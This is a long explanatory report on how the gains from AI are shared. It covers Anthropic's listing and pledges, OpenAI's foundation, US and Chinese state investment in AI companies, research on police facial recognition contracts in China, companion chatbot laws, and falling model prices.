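Index funds will buy Anthropic's shares once the indexes they track include the company. Many indexes weight a company by the shares that are available to trade, so the funds may hold relatively little of Anthropic at first. The federal government has also begun putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and these accounts hold funds that track American shares.

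Taxes spread some of the gains to people who own no shares, but often much later. Investors generally owe no tax on a share's rise in value until they sell, and heirs can avoid tax on gains made during the owner's lifetime. Federal tax on long-term gains is at most 23.8%, while the top rate on wages is 37%. Employees who receive shares as pay owe income tax on them, so Anthropic's listing should bring money to the Treasury and to California fairly soon.

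### Giving pledges and what the law enforces

Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At $83 a share, each pledge would be worth about $16 billion. Employees can also pledge shares, which the company matches, and about half do so, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Anthropic says these pledges and its own fund will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

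Donations of this size would be very unusual in American business. But a donor normally pays no capital gains tax on donated shares. A founder who had paid almost nothing for the stock could avoid up to $3.8 billion in federal tax by donating $16 billion of it instead of selling it. The public still gains overall if the money does good, but founders and their charities decide how to spend it instead of Congress. A promise to donate is also hard to enforce until the shares have moved to a charity.

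Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund could give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic mentions workers harmed by AI as a possible focus. Divided equally, the fund's $70 billion would be a one-time payment of about $520 to each American household.

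No household has a right to that money. Anthropic owns the fund outright and chose a limited liability company over a charity for flexibility. A charity would have to use its assets for charitable purposes, under the supervision of a state attorney general and the tax authorities. A limited liability company lets Anthropic act quickly and pay people directly, but it leaves outsiders with little power if Anthropic changes its plans.

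The company's legal form gives the public slightly more protection. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors can therefore turn down profitable business without breaching their duty.

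Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this balance, so a translator who lost work to Claude could not sue under this rule. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares.

OpenAI shares its gains through a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. After the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Later share sales may have reduced that percentage. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it appoints the company's directors. The law limits what a charity can do with its assets, so the foundation's stake is a firmer commitment than Anthropic's fund.

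How much the public receives will depend on how fast the foundation spends. It first committed $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks, without a deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of the value of its stake. Much of that stake is shares in a private company, which are hard to sell quickly. Spending slowly also leaves more to give later if OpenAI keeps growing, but it offers little to people who lose work now.

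### The US government as investor, toll collector and customer

The federal government has its own financial interest in the industry. In August 2025 it bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. It paid $20.47 a share for 433 million shares and agreed not to take a seat on the board. Every $10 rise in Intel's share price adds $4.3 billion to the value of the stake.

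The government's 25% share of approved chip sales to China would bring in $2.5 billion on sales of $10 billion. Taxpayers benefit if the money from either source reduces the need for other taxes or borrowing.

Both arrangements can distort policy. The officials who decide whether a chip is too dangerous to export work for a government that earns more when exports rise. Intel's competitors may also wonder whether the government will treat them fairly. A defender could reply that the government had already promised Intel the money, and that taxpayers now have shares in return, which grants alone would not have given them.

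The government can try to influence how AI companies behave by being their customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

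In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on the military. The $200 million contract equals only about 0.3% of Anthropic's current annual revenue. The label was a bigger threat because it could also stop other military contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

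Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The company had brought a separate challenge in a federal appeals court in Washington, so the ruling may not have ended the dispute.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments should decide by law how the military uses a technology, and that a private company's terms of service are a poor substitute for legislation. But any supplier may decline to sell a product for certain uses, and the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor without punishing Anthropic. Voters may want both a say over military AI and surveillance limits that Congress has not passed.

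### Should the public own part of AI companies?

Several politicians and companies want to give Americans a more direct share in AI. Bernie Sanders would make AI companies hand over shares, while Mark Kelly has proposed a fund financed by taxes. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025, though not specifically for AI.

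Alaska provides a working model. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, and residents receive the same amount whether or not they work or own shares.

The best argument for such a fund is that it works like insurance. If AI replaces many workers and profits rise sharply, people lose wages but receive larger dividends. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividends are small, but most people still have their jobs. Wages and unemployment benefits do not adjust in this way.

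However, the fund would have to be enormous to replace much income. If it owned 10% of Anthropic's issued shares, worth about $110 billion at the offer price, and paid out 4% a year, about 340 million Americans would each receive $13 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, it would need $8.5 trillion, about 15% of all the stocks and funds in the worked example.

Acquiring the shares is another problem. If the government bought them at today's prices, taxpayers would lose money if the AI boom collapsed. If it took them without paying, companies would probably argue in court that the Constitution requires compensation. Requiring companies to issue new shares to the fund would work more like a tax, but it would dilute the holdings of other shareholders, including pension savers.

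Ordinary taxes could achieve some of what a fund would. The federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits from whichever companies earn them, so it works better than a fund when nobody knows which companies will succeed. A fund works better when a company's value rises long before its profits do, as at Anthropic, because the fund gains immediately.

A public fund would give the government another reason to favour the companies it regulates. A safety rule that delayed a new model might reduce every citizen's dividend. Non-voting shares, like the ones Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, would keep officials from running the companies. Spreading the money across the whole stock market would make the fund less dependent on any one company, but even with both measures the government would still be tempted to protect their share prices.

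Equal payments would also do little for the people AI harms most. A translator who loses $50,000 a year needs retraining or income support, and a $1,000 dividend would replace only 2% of the loss. A fund could set aside part of its returns for displaced workers, but someone would have to decide who qualified, as with the transition wages proposed in Congress.

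## State investors and police contracts in Chinese AI

Chinese government bodies own shares in several frontier developers, usually through investment funds, although founders still control most of these companies. Profits from the shares go to public bodies first, so households gain only if those bodies spend the money on them. Governments are also customers, and the police have bought a great deal of facial recognition software. The police contracts raise the question of whether AI helps officials stay in power.

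### Who owns the main developers

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026 and had to name their main shareholders. Zhipu has since changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026). Private companies disclose less, but WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report from a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, traced their owners through corporate filings. The table gives the report's findings as of August 2026.

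| Developer | Founders' position | Government bodies | Large private investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (listed) | Eight allied shareholders hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant, Meituan |
| MiniMax (listed) | Yan Junjie holds 22.7% of shares but controls the vote | No figure given | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
| Moonshot AI (private) | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1% | Tencent, Alibaba |
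| DeepSeek (private) | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28% | Tencent, CATL |

The figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek cover only their Chinese operating companies. Moonshot also has a holding company abroad, whose shareholders do not appear in Chinese records.

MiniMax is the clearest case of private ownership. Before the listing, Alibaba held about 15%, the game developer miHoYo about 7% and Tencent just under 3%. Yan's shares carry ten votes each on most matters, which gave Yan 72.1% of the votes at the listing.

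Eighteen government bodies indirectly own a total of 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company, according to WireScreen. None of Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but some are funds that hold public money. WireScreen multiplied the stakes at each level, so if a city owns 30% of a fund that owns 10% of a company, the city's indirect stake is 3%. The largest government stake, 7.4%, belongs to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages China's national pension reserve. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%. A city earns money from such an indirect stake but usually gets no vote, because the fund's manager votes the shares.

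Alibaba needs state investors much less than a start-up does, because it pays for its AI mainly with income from online shopping and cloud computing. Its shares are listed in New York and Hong Kong, and many of its owners are foreign. It has also invested in three of the five competing start-ups that WireScreen examined, and Tencent has invested in all five. (The fifth is StepFun, which Shanghai's government also backs.) Much of the profit from Chinese AI may therefore go to the shareholders of Alibaba and Tencent.

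### DeepSeek's state investors

Liang, DeepSeek's founder, originally funded the company through a hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang led the round personally. Commercial investors reportedly got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. A national AI fund received a 0.28% stake, the only outside stake with a vote.

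DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in a second funding round in October. State investors supplied about 27% of it, compared with 2% in June, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman together contributed the same amount. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company records confirm several of these investors, including both telecoms groups.

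State investors did not acquire 27% of DeepSeek, because that figure is their share of the new money. Their stake depends on the company's valuation, which can be estimated from the first round:

- The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in June. If that bought its 0.28%, the whole company was worth about 357 billion yuan.
- State investors put in 0.27 × 105.5 = 28.5 billion yuan in October.
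- If DeepSeek was still worth 357 billion yuan before the new money arrived, they bought 28.5 / (357 + 105.5), or about 6%.
- If its value had doubled in the meantime, they bought about 3.5%.

Either stake would be far too small to outvote Liang, who has repeatedly told investors that the aim is artificial general intelligence. That goal differs from the government's emphasis on spreading existing AI through the economy, so the investors do not seem to have required a change of strategy before joining. But DeepSeek now has more reason to stay on good terms with state companies, especially if it needs to raise money again. It doubled the October round partway through, partly because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive.

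### How the state pays for AI

Governments in China can support a developer by buying shares, directly or through a fund, or by paying some of its bills.

A guidance fund is a government investment fund that tries to attract other investors. A city might put 200 million yuan into a fund, raise another 800 million from banks, state companies and private investors, and hire a manager to choose start-ups. The city often requires the fund to invest a minimum amount locally. By the end of 2022, governments at all levels had set up more than 2,100 guidance funds, with commitments of about 6.5 trillion yuan.

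| Instrument | Size | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| National venture capital guidance fund | Target of about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | Shares in young technology companies, through smaller funds |
| National chip fund, three phases since 2014 | About 687 billion yuan | Shares in chipmakers and their suppliers |
| National AI fund, set up in January 2025 | About 60 billion yuan | Shares in AI companies |
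| Special management shares | Typically 1% of a subsidiary | A board seat and influence over content |
| Compute vouchers | 600 million yuan in Shanghai in 2025; up to 500 million a year in Shenzhen | No shares |

Adding these sums together would count some money twice, because the third phase of the chip fund helped pay for the AI fund. The national guidance fund's total is a target that includes money from other investors, and the fund also covers technologies besides AI. Chan identifies robots and other "embodied AI" as one of that fund's main investment areas.

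Special management shares, often called golden shares, serve to give the state control more than profit. In 2020 a state-backed company paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. The stake let the company appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some content decisions. State-backed investors later took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese company and of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks similar because it is tiny and carries a vote, but WireScreen mentions no veto or board seat.

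Compute vouchers cut the price of renting computing power. If a start-up has a bill of 8 million yuan and a voucher covers half of it, the city pays the data centre 4 million. The city gets no shares in return, so it earns nothing directly if the start-up's model succeeds, but it hopes to gain from taxes and jobs.

### Where the returns go

Who receives a profit first depends on which kind of state investor owns the shares.

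| Investor | Example | Where a profit goes first |
|---|---|---|
| National pension reserve | 7.4% of Moonshot's Beijing company | The reserve, to cover future pension shortfalls |
| City or provincial government | Stakes in Moonshot and Zhipu | A local treasury or state investment company |
| Public university | Tsinghua's 3.5% of Zhipu | The university |
| State telecoms group | China Mobile's investment in DeepSeek | The company, which may pay dividends to the state and other shareholders |
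| National AI fund | Both DeepSeek rounds | The fund, for reinvestment or payment to its backers |

Under finance ministry rules from 2015, a government's capital and profits return to its treasury when the government leaves a fund. Before then, the fund may reinvest what it earns. Governments can also give up some of their profit to attract private partners. Dividends from central state companies go into a separate budget. Much of that budget goes to state companies, and part goes to the general budget, which funds public services.

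The pension reserve has the clearest link to the public. If Moonshot's Beijing company rose in value by $10 billion, the reserve's stake would gain $740 million, or about 50 cents for each of China's 1.4 billion people. The reserve holds more than 3 trillion yuan. The gain would help pay future pensions but would not raise current ones.

Zhipu has produced much larger gains on paper. Its shares closed at HK$130.60 on their first day of trading, 12.4% above the offer price, which valued the company at HK$57.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. These figures imply an offer price of about HK$116.20 and roughly 440 million shares, so government bodies' 4.9% stake was about 21.6 million shares. In July 2026 Zhipu offered new shares at HK$1,588 or more, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*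 (2026). At HK$1,588 a share, the government stake was worth about HK$34 billion, up from HK$2.5 billion at the original offer price. The increase equals about HK$23 (roughly $3) for each person in China.

Nobody will receive that $3. The bodies would have to sell their shares to realise the gain, and a large sale would push the price down. Dividends are also unlikely soon. Zhipu lost $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025), and it planned to spend about 70% of the money from its listing on research.

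Local ownership also distributes the gains unevenly. If Shenzhen earns a profit on Moonshot, its residents may get better schools or lower debts, but people in a poor inland province get nothing unless Beijing transfers money to them. The pension reserve covers the whole country but has a stake in only some of the developers.

### Waste and rivalry between cities

Cities compete for AI companies because a successful one brings tax revenue, jobs and prestige, and officials' careers have long depended partly on local growth. Zhipu, a Beijing company, benefited from this competition. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of at least 1.8 billion yuan in it. In July, two Shanghai state investors added 1 billion yuan, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). An article on the Beijing city government's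 website, *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), later presented Zhipu's stock market listing as proof that the capital was at the forefront of the global race.

Competition between cities gives developers a second chance if one city's officials misjudge them, but it also encourages cities to build the same things. Chinese media estimated in 2025 that up to 80% of the country's new AI computing capacity was unused, MIT Technology Review reported. Many local projects began in the excitement after ChatGPT's release, often under developers with little AI experience. The estimate is rough, and demand has grown a great deal since, so some of that capacity may have become useful.

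The chip industry has had worse failures. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, promised to build a 128 billion yuan factory, although its founders had no record of making advanced chips. A district government took over the company in 2020, before it had produced any chips commercially. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people connected with the national chip fund, including its president.

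These are conspicuous cases, and private investors also lose money on bad start-ups. Broader evidence is mixed. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that China's industrial policies, across all sectors, cost about 4% of national output a year and lowered productivity by about 1.2%. But *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) found that government funds chose AI companies with weaker early results than private funds did, and that these companies then grew faster. Private investors often followed the government's lead. Officials may have found promising companies that others had missed, although companies can also grow faster simply because they start small.

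The central government has acknowledged the problem. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds simply to lure companies from elsewhere. In July Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

### How police purchases respond to protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that Chinese officials benefit politically from AI, in *AI-tocracy*. They studied facial recognition, which the police can use to identify people at a protest or follow them afterwards. They asked whether protests led the police to buy more of it, whether it reduced later unrest, and whether the contracts helped the companies that won them.

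The researchers combined several large datasets:

- **Unrest:** 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020.
- **Purchases:** nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.
- **Companies:** official software registrations and export deals for 7,837 facial recognition companies.

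One contract, from 2018, required a system for a city police force in Heilongjiang Province that could cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers compared each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That means about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Police also bought more surveillance cameras.

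A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so a link between unrest and police purchases could be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. They used a statistical procedure to choose the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then measured how purchases responded to the part of unrest that the weather predicted. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

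### Whether the technology reduced unrest

The researchers tested whether places that had already bought more facial recognition technology saw a smaller effect from weather that favours protest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in this favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police AI was one standard deviation higher, the effect was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This suggests that police use of AI mattered, not just having a modern or well-run local government.

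The result concerns only how strongly unrest responds to the weather, so it does not mean that facial recognition prevented a quarter of all protests. It is also less certain than the result on purchases, because the estimate narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four main versions of the analysis. Police in areas with more AI may also have adopted other methods at the same time, although the researchers tested several other explanations, including past unrest and police hiring, and found that they did not explain the result.

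### What the contracts did for companies

The researchers called a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after winning their first such contract, companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

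Police contracts give AI companies both income and data. A company that trains its software on police video may be able to use what it learns in a product for shops or offices. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts suffered as a result.

Winning any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared police contracts with other government contracts from the same places. The police contracts led to nearly ten more products than the other contracts. After adjusting for company and contract size, the difference fell to about four and could have been due to chance, though it was statistically significant in a version that used the weather to predict unrest. The evidence that government contracts help companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that police contracts are especially valuable.

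The study has other limits. News reports miss some protests, particularly in a country that censors the media, although results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The main analysis excludes contracts with provincial governments, which issued almost 40% of the contracts in Xinjiang, one of China's most heavily policed regions. The study counts software products, so a minor program has as much weight as a major one. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

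### Does the finding apply to frontier models?

The study's contracts end in 2019, before ChatGPT, and its companies are not today's leaders in language models. WireScreen groups surveillance companies such as SenseTime and Megvii separately from DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other frontier start-ups.

The commercial benefit is probably weaker for frontier developers. Police video is much more useful for training facial recognition than for training a model that writes code, and frontier developers have many more customers outside government. But the political benefit could be greater, because a language model can summarise millions of messages for an official, while facial recognition only identifies people who appear on camera.

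A later paper by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern for AI from the United States. This supports the idea that governments buy the technology for political control, but does not show how well the technology works abroad.

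Evidence about language models consists mainly of individual cases. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. Some users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media, and one wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. These requests show what some officials wanted, but not whether they built the tools or whether the tools reduced dissent. Audits of Chinese chatbots have found that they refuse to answer some political questions, but those findings don't measure any effect on protest.

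Democracies buy similar technology. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of six systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information manipulation. The six include an American network of cameras that read number plates, and vans with live facial recognition that 13 British police forces use. Courts, elected councils and journalists can challenge such systems more easily in a democracy, though not always successfully. The researchers chose cases with plenty of available evidence, so their study cannot establish how common abuse is or measure its effect on protest.

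### Does state ownership serve the public?

One benefit of state ownership is that public investors share in gains that would otherwise go only to founders, funds and large internet companies. The pension reserve's stake in Moonshot gives the public a firmer claim to such gains than most American proposals for an AI wealth fund, because the reserve already exists. State investors may also wait longer for returns than private ones and may support companies in places that private funds ignore.

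The main weakness is that citizens have little say over how the money is used. A city can spend its profits on clinics, but it can also rescue a failing state company or invest in another fashionable industry. Residents cannot vote out the officials who decide, and they often cannot find out what their city owns. Even WireScreen had to trace funds through several layers to find Moonshot's public investors. The US government's stake in Intel raises some of the same conflicts of interest, but Congress and the press can question it openly.

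State ownership seems to matter more for who receives the profits and where companies expand than for what their models may say. DeepSeek was already publishing cheap, capable open-weight models when Liang funded it alone, which suggests that this public benefit does not require state shareholders. Political control does not require them either, since the CAC applies the same registration rules to Zhipu and to MiniMax, for which WireScreen reports no government stake.

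The police contracts are stronger evidence that AI serves officials' goals, because protests led to purchases and the purchases appear to have weakened later protests. Some residents may welcome the technology if it also reduces crime or violence. But the unrest in the study included demands for material aid and policy changes, and many protests in China are about unpaid wages. Without independent unions, workers have few ways other than protest to press an employer or a local government for money, so they lose leverage when technology makes protest harder.

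## What users get: rules for AI companions, cheap models and public opinion

People who own no AI shares can still gain from AI as users, if useful services are cheap or free and rules stop those services from harming them. Both China and a growing number of US states, for example, regulate companion chatbots. A companion chatbot plays the same character, such as a friend, a lover or a dead relative, over weeks or years of conversation with the user.

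### China's rules for AI companions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for AI companions on 27 December 2025. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling content to preventing addiction and other psychological harm. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (2026), on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

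| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users | Only those that offer continuous emotional interaction |
| A user threatens suicide | A person takes over the conversation and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
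| Minors | Emotional companionship only with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other companions if the child is under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on users' conversations | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, every two hours |
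| Fines | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health |

The final rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuous emotional interaction. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) concludes that regulators removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The clearest example is the requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026. If one in 10,000 of them threatened suicide in a month, ByteDance would need staff to take over about 1,270 conversations a day.

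The final rules are stricter than the draft in most of their protections for minors. The draft would have allowed a 16-year-old to have a virtual boyfriend with a parent's consent. The final rules prohibit this, but allow them to use a less intimate companion without asking a parent. Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can receive safety alerts, block characters and limit spending.

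Adults also gain some protection. A company may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. If it detects signs of dependence, it must show a pop-up reminding users that they are talking to AI. It also may not keep users talking when they try to leave. Users can copy or delete their chat histories.

The fines are trivial for a company like ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is a much bigger threat. The Measures give an injured user no share of the fines.

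### What happened after July

The Measures allow virtual partners for adults, but three of the most popular chatbots removed companions for everyone. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June and Alibaba's Qwen on 15 July, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, before deleting them.

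ByteDance's decision suggests a practical reason. A general chatbot would have to check ages and watch for dependence among hundreds of millions of people, most of whom may never use a companion. A separate app limits that work to people who want a companion. Companies were also already worried about sexual content. In *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, Maynard writes that Shanghai's internet regulator reported removing more than 14,000 user-made companions in a campaign against misuse of AI.

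Many users were distressed. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a postgraduate student who had talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an imitation of her former boyfriend. She said it had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, but she would still pay to have it back.

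Chen's case shows why it is hard to judge whether the rules helped, since she lost something she valued but also thought was harming her. Some users moved to other apps, several of which began requiring identity checks, so the shutdown may have changed where people use companions more than how much they use them. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), the law professor Angela Zhang doubts that the rules will seriously hold back the industry. Some Chinese users suspect that the government really aims to raise the birth rate, but the report gives no other evidence for this.

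In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors by an official research centre, more than 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The survey cannot establish whether AI made these children withdraw or whether withdrawn children turned to AI. But repeating it would help show whether such feelings became less common after the rules took effect.

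### Companion laws in American states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to signs of a crisis.

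| State | In force | Examples of duties | Can users sue under the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion is AI; referral to crisis services | No, the attorney general enforces it |
| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | Plan for users at risk of suicide; reminders to minors every three hours | Yes |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | 2027 | No simulated romantic interest in minors | Yes |
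| Washington (HB 2225) | 2027 | Hourly reminders to minors; plan for users with signs of eating disorders | Yes |

The right to sue is the main difference from China. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that California, Oregon and Washington all let individuals sue. In California, someone injured by a violation can claim actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a company failed to send an injured child 30 required reminders, and a court counted each omission as a violation, the family could receive $30,000. That is about as much as the highest fine in the Chinese Measures, which would go to the government instead of the family.

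Legal analysts disagree about whether the other two states, Oregon and Washington, provide fixed damages. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* says Oregon does, while the Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists them for California and Washington. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists them for both Oregon and Washington. Fixed damages matter because psychological harm is hard to price, and few families would sue if they had to prove an exact loss.

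An American family usually sues after the harm has occurred, and it must find a lawyer and show that the violation caused an injury. A Chinese regulator can act before anyone is hurt, but an American family can sue without persuading an official to take up its case.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Governor Newsom signed it as part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Age checks also burden adults, who may have to hand over an identity document or a photograph before discussing private matters with a chatbot.

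The laws also don't clearly separate companions from ordinary products. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* identifies this problem in both the Oregon and Washington laws. A shop's chatbot that remembers customers and chats warmly with them might count as a companion.

It is too early to measure the effect of the American laws because most are not yet in force. Companies had already begun to change. Character.AI, a popular American companion app, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, after several families sued it and just before California's first law took effect. Lawsuits under older laws and bad publicity can therefore explain at least some of the improvement.

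### How prices have fallen

Most people pay nothing to use a chatbot, while businesses and software developers usually pay by the token. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. According to Stanford's AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Chinese models have often been the cheapest. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5. Their prices at the time were:

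| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10.00 |

A small business whose software read ten million tokens and wrote two million each month would have paid $3.64 a month for DeepSeek and $32.50 for GPT-5. Both companies have since released newer models, so these are not today's prices. The real difference in cost also depends on how many tokens each model needs to finish a task and how often it makes mistakes.

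### What open-weight models add

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete to offer the same model at a low price. Users can also run a model on their own machines and keep their data there. If Li's companion had used a model running on her own computer, ByteDance could not have taken it away. But the largest open models need far more computing power than a home computer has.

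Chinese open models have spread well beyond China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks their use through software projects, scientific papers and patents. Researchers in China and the United States used or discussed Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Software developers in both countries adopted major open models at a similar pace just after release, but adoption levelled off earlier in the United States.

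Releasing a model's weights also lets other people improve it. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the original models on standard tests. The advantage was largest for small models, which ordinary users can run most easily.

American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA but almost never mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the US patent office generally publishes applications 18 months after filing and Chinese models became popular later than ChatGPT.

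Access to the strongest models is less certain. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* argues that the period of wide access to the best models is ending, because Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations. Anthropic did release Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June 2026, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The US government later restricted access for foreign users, which showed that a government can also cut users off.

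### What AI tools are worth to users

A free chatbot can be worth a lot to its users. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to a user and what the user pays for it. If a student would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free, the surplus is $30 a month, and the company earns no revenue from the student.

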